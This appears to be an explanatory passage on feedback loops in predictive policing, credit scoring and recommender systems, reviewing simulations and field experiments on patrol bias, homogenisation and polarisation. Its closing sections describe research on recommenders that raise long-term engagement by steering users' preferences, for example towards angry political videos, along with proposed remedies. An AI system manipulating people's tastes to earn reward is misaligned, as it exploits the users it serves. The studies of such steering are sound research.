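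This process can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B's share will typically need more than 350 years of daily patrols to reach 60 per cent. It is much faster when the crime rates are further apart, or when the system gives less weight to old records, as PredPol's did.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The starting balls matched the number of recorded drug incidents in three areas: the one with the most (609), the one with the second most (379), and one picked at random (7). Each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day, to imitate how PredPol gives less weight to older incidents. The areas had an estimated 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 drug crimes per day, respectively. The busiest area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one, but only about one and a half times as much estimated drug crime.

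In both comparisons, the urn model moved towards sending every patrol to the busiest area over 1,000 simulated days. The correct share was 56.7 per cent in the first comparison and 61.0 per cent in the second.

### Crimes that residents report

Police also hear about crime from residents, who can call from either area regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the urn and gave them the same total weight as the officer's discoveries. The last column below comes from putting the Oakland crime rates into their formula for the long-run share.

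| Busiest area compared with | Correct share of patrols | Long-run share, officer's discoveries only | Long-run share, with residents' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-busiest area | 56.7% | 100% | about 60% |
| Randomly chosen area | 61.0% | 100% | about 66% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that the urn still settles on the wrong answer, but the error falls from around 40 percentage points to between three and five. In the example with crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, B would get 53.6 per cent of the patrols instead of all of them.

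This improvement depends on residents in both areas reporting crime at its true rate. In 2022, Americans reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police, and in earlier federal figures, Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report than white and richer ones. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which districts with low reporting rates got fewer predicted hotspots whatever their actual crime rate. This error can occur without a feedback loop, but it would become part of one if patrols changed how willing residents were to call the police, which the urn model leaves out.

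### Discounting crimes by how often police were there

Ensign and colleagues offer a simple correction. When the officer finds a crime, she draws a second ball from the urn and adds a new ball only if the second is a different colour from the first. She therefore discards a larger share of the incidents in areas she visits more often.

If she spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on one day in ten in both, her raw record shows 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps about a tenth of the crimes from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves nine from each.

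Survey statisticians have used the same principle since 1952, when Horvitz and Thompson proposed weighting each observation by one divided by the chance of making it. Weighting avoids throwing data away. Each crime in A would count as 1.11 and each crime in B as 10, so both areas would get a total of 100. Residents' reports don't need weighting, because they don't depend on where the officer went.

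A police force could apply the correction without changing its software by filtering incidents before entering them. Ensign and colleagues tested this on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated year-long runs. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle near the correct crime rates. With the filter, they still fluctuated, but around the correct rates.

The correction requires a reliable log of where officers went. It cannot help with areas they never visit, because there are no incidents to reweight. Its estimates are unreliable for areas they rarely visit, where a single incident may count as ten. It also adjusts only for the number of visits, so if officers search more people per visit in one area than in another, the corrected record will still exaggerate crime in the area with more searches per visit.

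### The vendor's reply and the Los Angeles trial

PredPol objected that it did not sell the kind of drug-crime forecasts Lum and Isaac had simulated. In *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* (Mic, 2016), its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said the product forecast crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft, and left out drug crime because officers could enforce drug laws selectively.

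This reply is serious because a burglary usually enters the record when the victim calls the police, whether or not officers are patrolling that street. In the urn model, PredPol's policy amounts to giving most of the weight to residents' reports. HRDAG answered that every kind of crime record reflects uneven police attention or uneven reporting. That supports the claim that the predictions will be biased, but a runaway loop also requires patrols to add incidents to the data.

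The main field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with twenty boxes to patrol when they had time. PredPol's algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days and a police analyst chose them on the others, but the officers did not know which. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

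*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days when an algorithm chose the boxes for police to patrol with arrests on days when it did not. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly. On the algorithm's days, total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. However, police made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes chosen by the algorithm as inside those chosen on the other days.

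Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. In two divisions, arrests per crime were about the same in both kinds of box. In the third, Foothill, the rate was lower in the algorithm's boxes (8.5 per cent) than in the others (14.9 per cent).

Brantingham and Mohler were founders of PredPol, but they acknowledge the limits of the trial. It found no detectable difference between the racial mix of arrests under the algorithm and under human analysts. It cannot show whether the analysts' patrols were fair, and it did not count stops or searches that ended without an arrest.

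The experiment also did not test a feedback loop. The two kinds of map alternated at random, so crimes recorded under either one could enter the same later forecasts, and no division took part for more than eight months. But the doubling of arrests suggests that if a police force trained such a system on arrests, the extra arrests would raise the predictions for the same boxes. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use data on arrests or on crimes that officers choose whether to pursue.

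### Baltimore, where patrols drifted the other way

If police forces gave up predictive software, many would return to hot-spot policing, in which officers patrol areas where recent crimes cluster. Semsar and colleagues therefore compared PredPol's algorithm with this older method, using simulated patrols and real crime records from Baltimore.

Each simulation ran for 300 days from January 2019. The algorithm distributed 40 or 400 officers among the city's neighbourhoods, and each officer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting any crime in their neighbourhood. Two officers would therefore detect 75 per cent of the crimes there, and officers would detect none in a neighbourhood to which the algorithm sent nobody. In half of the simulations, residents also reported 40 per cent of crimes. All detected and reported crimes went into the next day's data. Semsar and colleagues ran eight versions,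 which differed in the number of officers, whether residents reported crimes, and whether the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight versions. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods over time in all eight. Hot-spot patrols also became less evenly spread in six versions when the method used one month of records, but in only three when it used a longer history. By the last day, hot-spot policing with the longer history was detecting the most crime in six of the eight versions.

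The direction of the drift also differs from the usual account. PredPol's algorithm moved patrols towards white neighbourhoods in most versions when the data covered all crimes, but towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults. The racial gap sometimes narrowed during a simulation, but only when patrols had started out concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and were drifting towards the other's. A longer run might have reopened the gap in the opposite direction.

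These results are good evidence that the loop can arise without sophisticated software, and that its direction depends on which crimes are used as input. They are weaker evidence about fairness to residents, because Semsar and colleagues treated the police database as a complete list of crimes, an assumption Lum and Isaac had set out to challenge. If Baltimore's police had been overlooking crime in some white neighbourhoods, patrols that found that crime would count as excessive in the simulation. The simulation also assumed that every neighbourhood reports crime at the same rate and that patrols never deter crime.

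### What happened to real predictions

In 2021 the American news organisations The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million crime predictions for 38 cities and counties, which PredPol had left on an unsecured server. The software tended to target areas with more Black, Latino and poor residents. In 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of most Black residents in four places and most Latino residents in seven.

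The Markup had no independent count of crime, so it could not determine how much of the difference reflected real crime and how much reflected past policing. PredPol's chief executive argued that an alternative algorithm with smaller racial differences would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". The analysis does show that the software's recommendations fell unevenly and resembled existing arrest patterns.

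Those recommendations could have created a feedback loop only if police acted on them. The Markup obtained arrest data from eleven departments and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. Only one department, in Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a few days of data on where its officers had gone.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined the Plainfield records. Officers had entered 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidences because the department never used the software to direct patrols. But a retired sergeant's endorsement on the software company's website described training more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted locations, which the department could not explain. None of the other 37 departments could name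 an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction.

The software's accuracy could be tested in Plainfield because police there largely ignored its predictions. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that when an officer visits a predicted location and no crime follows, the prediction may have been wrong or the visit may have prevented the crime. The Markup therefore excluded predictions for locations that police had visited and checked the remaining 23,631. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type in the right place and shift. Most were bound to fail because the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never recorded more than 22 crimes of any kind in one day.

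The evidence for a closed loop in predictive policing therefore comes from simulations. Ensign and colleagues write that earlier work had "empirically shown" the danger, but they cite a simulation by Lum and Isaac. To observe the loop in a real city, researchers would need a full record of each cycle, including where officers went and how each incident was discovered. Of the 38 departments, only Plainfield supplied a usable record of even the patrols.

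### Predictive policing after PredPol

The Los Angeles police, PredPol's earliest customer, dropped the software in 2020, citing its cost. A year earlier, the department's inspector general had found that the software's effect on crime was unclear, according to a WIRED report reposted in TGN's Newsletter. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, explaining that customers had found more value in accountability and transparency than in the "predictive" side of the business (Santa Cruz Works, *Geolitica*).

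Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to ResourceRouter, a patrol-management product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime-prediction code, though it had owned HunchLab, a competing prediction product, since 2018. SoundThinking (2025) reported that ResourceRouter's customer base more than doubled in 2024.

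Police forces still use prediction in 2026, for people as well as places. In September, Techdirt's *Predictive policing* page quoted a 404 Media investigation into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. Selective observation could be a bigger problem here than with patrols, because police can find contraband only in the cars they search, and drivers they never stop will not report their own.

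*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly et al., 2026) reports a British study in which 30 police officers, community representatives and academics rated thirteen uses of AI. All three groups that rated hotspot mapping called it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks, while all four that rated the profiling of individuals called it unacceptable.

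EU law makes a similar distinction. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act prohibits systems that assess a particular person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, this leaves other forms of crime forecasting legal. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission's guidelines exempt predictions about places, unless police use the location data to profile a person. A system like PredPol's, which forecasts burglaries by location, would therefore fall outside the ban. The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action.

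### Borrowers who never get a loan

The problem is harder for lenders because nobody can report whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, whereas a resident can report a burglary on a street where no officer patrols. Another lender might accept the applicant and record whether she repays, though this is less likely if many lenders use the same model.

In an invented example, a lender accepts people from any group whose estimated repayment rate is at least 90 per cent. Recent immigrants would repay 92 per cent of the time, but the lender has made only 20 loans to them, and 17 were repaid, which is 85 per cent. A result at least that bad would happen by chance about one time in five. The lender stops accepting recent immigrants, so it collects no new data on their repayments, and its estimate stays at 85 per cent however often it retrains its model.

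A lender that overestimates how likely a group is to repay tends to correct its mistake, because it makes more loans to the group, sees more defaults and lowers its estimate. The errors that last are mostly the ones that exclude people, as when an employer wrongly stops hiring a type of applicant after a few bad hires.

The records of accepted applicants can mislead too. Suppose loan officers accept low-income applicants only after a conversation persuades them that the applicant's job is secure, and they never record the reason. The lender's data will show low-income borrowers repaying very well. A model fitted to the data may then rate all low-income applicants as safe, including those the officers would have refused.

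Credit analysts estimate the missing outcomes with techniques called reject inference. One approach is to assume that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same recorded facts. In the example of the unrecorded conversations, that assumption is false, and the lender could not discover this from its files.

A lender can estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid by accepting a few of them at random. Suppose 4,000 people fall below the lender's threshold and it gives loans to 5 per cent of them, chosen by lottery. Of those 200 borrowers, 164 repay. Each borrower represents 20 applicants, so the lender can estimate that about 3,280 of the 4,000 would have repaid, or 82 per cent, give or take about five percentage points. This is the same weighting that corrects the patrol data, and it likewise requires that every applicant have some chance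 of acceptance and that the lender know that chance.

An average repayment rate of 82 per cent would confirm that the lender was right to reject most of these people, but the results for particular groups would be more useful. If 50 of the 200 borrowers were recent immigrants and 46 of them repaid, the lender could combine these 50 loans with its original 20, making 63 repayments out of 70. That is exactly 90 per cent, enough to start lending to the group again and keep learning about it. The lender could also check whether people just below the threshold repaid more often than people far below it, and whether low-income borrowers chosen by lottery did worse than those its officers had picked.

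The lottery in this example leads to 36 defaults. The lender could reduce that number by giving better odds to applicants just below the threshold, as long as it recorded the odds and adjusted the weights. Another option is to favour applicants whose prospects are most uncertain, as Li, Raymond and Bergman's second hiring model did. An employer or lender can learn more per decision this way, but the applicants it selects are not a representative sample of those it would otherwise reject.

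Random acceptance also affects the people it selects differently than random patrols do. Most applicants accepted at random get a loan they wanted and can repay, though those who default end up with debts and a worse credit record. Random patrols would bring extra police attention to people who had not asked for it.

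## Recommendation systems that learn from choices they prompted

A recommender has no data on how a customer would have responded to a book it never showed her, just as a lender has no data on how a rejected applicant would have repaid. But a recommender makes far more decisions than a lender. It may choose items for the same person many times a day and use each response to choose the next ones.

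Few people rate what they read, watch or hear, so platforms mostly estimate taste from clicks, purchases and viewing time. One common method, matrix factorisation, starts with a table that has a row for each user, a column for each item, and an entry wherever a user chose an item. It gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, then adjusts the numbers until combining a user's list with an item's list reproduces the known entries as closely as possible. It then uses the lists to estimate the missing entries.

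Suppose each list has two numbers, which happen to correspond to crime and history. If a reader's numbers are 0.9 and 0.1 and a novel's are 0.8 and 0.3, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Real lists are longer, and their numbers have no labels.

A blank in the table is ambiguous. The reader may have seen the book and ignored it, or she may never have seen it. For any item,

P(click) = P(shown) × P(click if shown).

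Because the first factor depends on the recommender and only the second measures taste, a model that treats clicks as a measure of taste is partly learning from its own earlier recommendations.

### A lead of one click

Suppose listeners like two songs equally and click on each song half of the times they see it. After five showings each, the first song has 3 clicks and the second has 2, by chance. From then on, the system always shows the song with more clicks. Over the next 1,000 showings, the first song gains about 500 clicks, while the second gains none because nobody sees it. The totals are then about 503 and 2.

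Dividing clicks by showings removes most of the misleading gap between the two songs. The first song has 503 clicks from 1,005 showings, or 50 per cent, and the second has 2 from 5, or 40 per cent. The second song still looks worse, and a system that shows only the song with the higher rate will never collect the evidence to correct this.

Now suppose that the system picks a song at random for 100 of the 1,000 showings. The second song gets about 50 of these and about 25 clicks, which brings it to 27 clicks from 55 showings, or 49 per cent. The first has about 478 from 955, or 50 per cent. The raw clicks still favour the first song by 478 to 27, but the rates reveal the tie. (Weighting crimes by how often officers visited an area works on the same principle.)

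The random showings lose no clicks here because listeners like both songs equally. If they clicked on the second song only 10 per cent of the time, showing it 50 times in place of the first would lose about 20 clicks.

### Retraining in simulated communities

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates this kind of loop in a community of 100 users. Each user chooses one item per round for 100 rounds. The users' tastes stay fixed, ten new items arrive every round, and nobody can choose the same item twice.

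Items near the top of the list had an advantage. Each user multiplied the enjoyment she expected from an item by n^(−0.8), where n was its position, and chose the item with the highest result. The multiplier for tenth place was about 0.16, so she would choose that item over the top one only if she expected to enjoy it more than six times as much.

Chaney and colleagues tested four common kinds of recommender, based on overall popularity, item attributes, the choices of a user's friends, and matrix factorisation. They compared these with random recommendations and an ideal system that ranked items by how much each user would enjoy them.

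Chaney and colleagues measured the similarity between two users with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. Two users who choose ten items each and have five in common score 5/15, or one third. Some overlap is desirable because some people have similar tastes, so the researchers counted only the overlap beyond what the ideal system produced.

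Training each recommender once, halfway through, made similar users slightly too alike, but their similarity then returned to the ideal level. When retrained after every round from the tenth onwards, all four recommenders made users more alike than the ideal system did, and the excess kept growing with no corresponding gain in enjoyment. The users who lost the most enjoyment relative to the ideal system tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. This fits the idea that the loop serves people with unusual tastes badly, although the correlation does not establish that homogenisation caused the loss.

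In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran it 400 times for each recommender, compared with ten in the original. Repeated training again produced much more homogenisation than a single round of training. But a recommender trained only once could recommend only items from the first 50 rounds, and users came across later items by chance. Part of the difference may therefore come from which items each recommender could recommend, rather than from the feedback loop.

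The simulated users also knew in advance about 98 per cent of how much they would enjoy each item. The recommenders therefore had little chance to help by introducing them to things they would not have thought of, which is one of the main reasons for having a recommender.

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, isolated the loop more cleanly by comparing two copies of the same matrix-factorisation model. One learned from users' responses to its own recommendations, and the other from their responses to randomly chosen items. Chaney and colleagues compared a recommender with an ideal system, so the difference they measured also includes the effect of any tendency of the algorithm itself to treat different people alike.

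Feedback increased homogenisation in a simulation based on real film ratings, but in a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the model without a feedback loop gave users more similar recommendations. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback can sometimes reduce homogenisation, and that the algorithm's design and the amount of data can matter more than the loop. One possible explanation for the reduction is that early chance clicks push users apart. For example, one listener's system might settle on the first song and another's on the second.

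The two teams measured slightly different things. Krauth and colleagues looked at what the system recommended, while Chaney and colleagues looked at what users chose. Even so, the result means growing similarity among a platform's users is weak evidence of a feedback loop.

### The choice of algorithm and how often people follow it

In a 2025 simulation of Amazon shoppers, Barlacchi and colleagues compared seven algorithms and varied how often shoppers followed the recommendations. LightGCN, which treats purchases as a network linking shoppers and items, had the strongest homogenising effect. The average overlap between two shoppers was 110 per cent higher when shoppers followed every recommendation than when they followed none. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items.

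NeuMF, which uses a neural network for matrix factorisation, reduced the overlap by as much as 33 per cent. When shoppers relied fully on its recommendations, collective diversity was about the same as when they didn't use them at all. NeuMF was also the most accurate of the seven at predicting purchases, so in this simulation a shop could have avoided homogenisation without losing accuracy. However, the items were product categories such as vitamins, so two shoppers who bought different brands counted as buying the same thing.

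In their 2026 simulations, Barlacchi and colleagues found that three algorithms more than doubled the overlap between Amazon shoppers when shoppers relied fully on recommendations. On listening data from the music site Last.fm, no algorithm raised overlap by more than about 15 per cent, probably because 366 listeners were choosing among 9,254 artists and had little in common to begin with. Two of the three algorithms, BPR and SpectralCF, had increased overlap only moderately in the 2025 simulation. The size of the effect therefore depends on details such as which shoppers the researchers include and how they retrain the model, even for the same algorithm and shop.

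These simulations also changed how the team interprets the diversity paradox, in which recommendations make each person's choices more varied but the group's choices less so. The paradox usually comes from comparing people at the end of a study. In an invented example, the Gini coefficient, which measures how uneven a person's purchases are, rises over two years from 0.40 to 0.60 among people who ignore recommendations and from 0.30 to 0.50 among people who always follow them. The followers' coefficient is 0.10 lower at the end, so their purchases are more varied than the other group's. But both coefficients have risen by 0.20, so both groups' purchases have become less varied.

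Barlacchi and colleagues found this pattern for individuals in both datasets. The Gini coefficient also overstated some of the followers' extra variety. With SpectralCF, Last.fm listeners mainly divided their time more evenly among artists they already played, which lowers the coefficient even when they discover no new artists.

For the group as a whole, purchases and listening became more concentrated over time, but more and more slowly. Concentration seemed to approach a limit in the simulations, unlike in the urn model of policing, where one area eventually received every patrol.

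### Shopping, podcasts and music

Field experiments have also produced conflicting results on the diversity paradox. In one that Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar (2018) ran with an online retailer, recommendations based on other customers' behaviour increased individual diversity and reduced collective diversity. Barlacchi and colleagues cite this result as support for their simulations.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), by David Holtz and colleagues, reports an experiment with about 900,000 Spotify users in seventeen countries. Some users received podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, while others saw podcasts that were popular with people of similar age and background. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 29 per cent. It reduced the diversity of each person's podcasts by 11.5 per cent, but increased the diversity of podcasts streamed by all users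 combined by 6 per cent.

The teams' different comparisons help reconcile their results. Lee and Hosanagar compared shopping with and without recommendations. Holtz and colleagues compared personalised recommendations with lists of popular podcasts, which already steer many people to the same few programmes. Almost any personalised list would spread a large audience across more programmes than those lists do.

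The personalised recommendations also affected what people streamed from parts of the app that the experiment did not change. This influence runs only one way, from recommendations to listening, but it shows how a recommendation can affect streams that look spontaneous in the data. A later model trained on those streams would have difficulty distinguishing them from choices the user would have made anyway.

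In an observational study of Spotify, Ashton Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that people whose listening became more varied over time tended to shift away from algorithmic recommendations. Those listeners may simply have become more curious, so the finding is weaker evidence that recommendations narrow people's listening than the experiment is.

### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes on YouTube

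Worries about the political effects of recommenders have focused on YouTube. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two claims that these worries combine. The first is that recommenders create filter bubbles by offering people more of what they already watch. The second is that they lead people down rabbit holes by offering increasingly extreme versions of it.

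Researchers often look for both with sock puppets, automated accounts that watch videos according to a script. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) used accounts that first watched videos promoting misinformation and then videos debunking it. In some cases, a bubble was detectable after 20 videos.

Other audits, which Liu and colleagues review, reached mixed results. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 sock puppets and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos. In a later study by the same group, videos became only slightly more extreme as an account followed more recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their accounts the browsing histories of real people and found that an extremist history soon stopped affecting the recommendations if the account switched to moderate videos.

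A sock puppet shows what YouTube would recommend to someone who behaved in a certain way, but not whether real people behave that way. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tracked the browsing of a large representative sample and found that people often reached videos through links on other websites. Chen and colleagues found that viewers of extreme channels tended to be subscribed to them already. Recommendations are therefore less likely to account for most of the viewing, though they may have first introduced some viewers to those channels.

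YouTube also keeps changing its system, so an accurate audit can soon be out of date. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) found that the system was still likely to follow one conspiracy video with another, but less so than a year earlier. The study did not cover personalised recommendations, which may have a stronger effect on people who regularly watch such videos.

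Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change opinions by building a site that resembled YouTube and running four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each of the next videos from four recommendations. Some participants got three recommendations on the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even split. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

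The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole by assigning people to a sequence of videos that was either equally extreme throughout or increasingly extreme, and it also found no substantial effect. The first video did shift moderates' views, so the surveys could detect at least some kinds of persuasion.

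*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) describes a much smaller experiment that had found an effect. Cho and colleagues manipulated the search and viewing histories of 108 undergraduates before showing them recommendations about the 2016 US presidential election. The recommendations reinforced the students' existing political beliefs. Liu and colleagues had about eighty times as many participants, so their study gives better evidence about the average person. But it does not rule out effects on small groups of vulnerable people, or on anyone who watches for years.

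### Turning a feed's algorithm off, and turning it on

The largest experiments on social media feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 20,000 users of each platform and switched some of them from the usual feed to a chronological one. Over three months, those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content than users who kept the usual feed, but their political attitudes did not differ significantly.

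In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and cut the content some of them saw from like-minded sources by around a third. They found no measurable effect on attitudes either. Both teams worked with Meta, which owns the platforms, and according to The Decoder they could test only changes the company approved in advance.

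All of these participants already used Facebook or Instagram. The experiments therefore could not show whether the algorithm had shaped their views before the researchers turned it off, as Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* explains.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with an independent experiment on 4,965 active American users of X in 2023. Some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds for seven weeks, so they could study the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

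Turning the algorithm on increased engagement and moved opinions on current issues in a conservative direction. People who switched to it became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Gauthier and colleagues also report that the share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable rose by 5.5 points. Turning the algorithm off had little effect, as on Facebook and Instagram, and neither change detectably affected which party people identified with.

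The difference seems to come partly from whom people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news outlets. Gauthier and colleagues found that people exposed to it began to follow conservative activists, and kept following them after it was switched off. But users who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also have differed from those who had not, which could explain part of the result.

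The accounts a person follows help determine her future feed, even a chronological one. The X experiment is therefore evidence that a recommender can change behaviour in a way that affects what the same person sees later. It does not show a closed loop, because Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether the new follows changed a later version of X's ranking model.

Researchers can now also alter a feed without the platform's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign, they moved these posts up in some people's feeds, moved them down in others', and left the rest unchanged. People who saw fewer hostile posts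 felt more than 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt cooler by a similar amount.

The change in either direction was about as large as three years of the recent trend in Americans' hostility towards the other party. An expert consulted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from the size of the effect, because the participants' feeds were already full of politics and the campaign was at its most heated. The expert also suggested that other experiments had found so little because they changed how many opposing views people saw, while this one changed how much hostility they saw.

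### What a short experiment leaves out

Small effects may accumulate. If a feed moved people's views by 0.1 points a week on a 100-point scale, the difference after seven weeks would be 0.7 points, which an experiment with 2,500 people in each group could easily miss. If the effect never faded, the same feed would move their views 26 points in five years. But effects can fade as people get used to a feed or leave the platform, so multiplying a short-term result by the number of weeks in a year would be as unreliable as assuming that nothing further happens.

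The X experiment affected opinions on current issues but not political identity. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that this may be because political identity takes much longer to shift.

Comparing the two groups in an experiment can reveal how a feed affects its readers, but even a longer experiment would not show how the readers' changed behaviour affects the next model. A platform usually trains its ranking model on data from all its users, so a few thousand participants have almost no effect on it. Both groups also share the same retrained model and see posts by the same creators, who adapt to what attracts attention across the platform. To measure the effect on the next model, a platform would have to train separate models on separate groups for several rounds and limit contact between the groups.

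### Gaining clicks by changing the user

Chaney and colleagues assumed that people's tastes stay the same and that a recommender estimates them badly. If recommendations can change tastes, a system rewarded for long-term engagement may do better by changing what people want than by giving them what they want now.

Suppose a man clicks on 30 of every 100 videos about local history and 25 of every 100 angry political videos. Each week that he sees the political ones, he clicks on one more per hundred, up to a limit of 60. At 100 videos a week, a system that maximizes clicks for the current week will show him history and collect 1,560 clicks in a year. A system that maximizes clicks over the whole year will show him politics. It will get fewer clicks in each of the first five weeks, but about 2,490 by the end of the year. The second system can do this just by learning which sequence of videos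 leads to a higher total, without any representation of persuasion or harm.

This is a form of what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike argued in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that it can also arise in systems that nobody designed to plan ahead. Engineers might train each version of a recommender to maximise immediate clicks, but keep the versions that do best over several months. This favours versions that happen to change their users in profitable ways. In a simulated recommender, Krueger and colleagues found that strong selection of this kind improved performance by changing the users. One remedy they tested was to keep moving systems between groups of users, so that no system benefited from the changes it had caused.

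Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed checking, before a recommender is released, how it would change people's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they used past behaviour to predict these changes, and penalised the system for shifting preferences too far from how they would otherwise have developed. The method worked in simulations. On a real platform, someone would have to decide which changes are acceptable, since people also use recommenders to develop new tastes.

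Users' preferences can keep shifting even if the system does not predict how its recommendations will change them. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled a user's interest in each item as a number that rises when she clicks on the item and falls when she sees it without clicking. They call the loop degenerate if her interests move away from their starting point without limit. In the model, making some recommendations at random and adding new items slowed this drift.

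*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) similarly analyses users who come to like whatever a matrix-factorisation system shows them. The system may end up showing a user mostly objectionable videos, and she may begin to seek them out. Both results depend on an assumption about how exposure changes taste, so neither is evidence that real users change in this way.

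The experiments on X provide some of that evidence, because they showed that a feed can change people's opinions and feelings within weeks. People with less hostile feeds also spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder. A system that maximised engagement would therefore tend to keep the hostile posts, even if they changed nobody. So the drop in engagement does not show that X's algorithm promoted those posts because of their long-term effect on users.

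An auditor could look for recommendations that lose clicks at first and gain them only after the user's tastes have changed, like the political videos in the example. None of the experiments on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram or X tested for this, so the argument that the incentive exists remains theoretical, with support from simulations.

### Remedies and their costs

Random recommendations provide the best data, but Krauth and colleagues reject a fully random system because it would make the service unacceptably worse. Making a small share of recommendations random is more practical, but it yields little data on each item in a large catalogue. To show each of a million songs 50 times, a platform that picked 1 per cent of its recommendations at random would have to make five billion recommendations. It could learn more from each showing by favouring items about which it has little data, as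 the second hiring model did with applicants whose suitability was uncertain. The people who see these experimental choices get worse recommendations so that everyone who uses the platform later can get better ones.

Platforms can also correct the data they already have. Krauth and colleagues use the same kind of weighting as for patrols and loans, so a response counts for more if the system was unlikely to have recommended that item to that person. This requires the platform to store the probability of each recommendation. Chaney and colleagues also advise platforms to log the recommender's actions alongside users' actions, and found in preliminary tests that weighting could increase enjoyment while reducing homogenisation.

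Ordinary weighting fails when a recommendation has zero probability, as a repeat does when a platform never recommends the same film twice. Krauth and colleagues instead use responses from other times. They assume that a recommendation has the same effect whenever it appears, that it does not affect responses to other items, and that every item had some chance of appearing at some point. The first assumption does not hold if recommendations change people's tastes. A model that lets tastes vary over time might help, but Krauth and colleagues only outline one.

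In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, their correction reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier method. A model that learned from randomly chosen items was still more accurate in most of their other tests. The correction also increased homogenisation in the simulation where feedback had been reducing it. A platform that wants its users to see a wider range of items therefore cannot rely on estimating their tastes more accurately.

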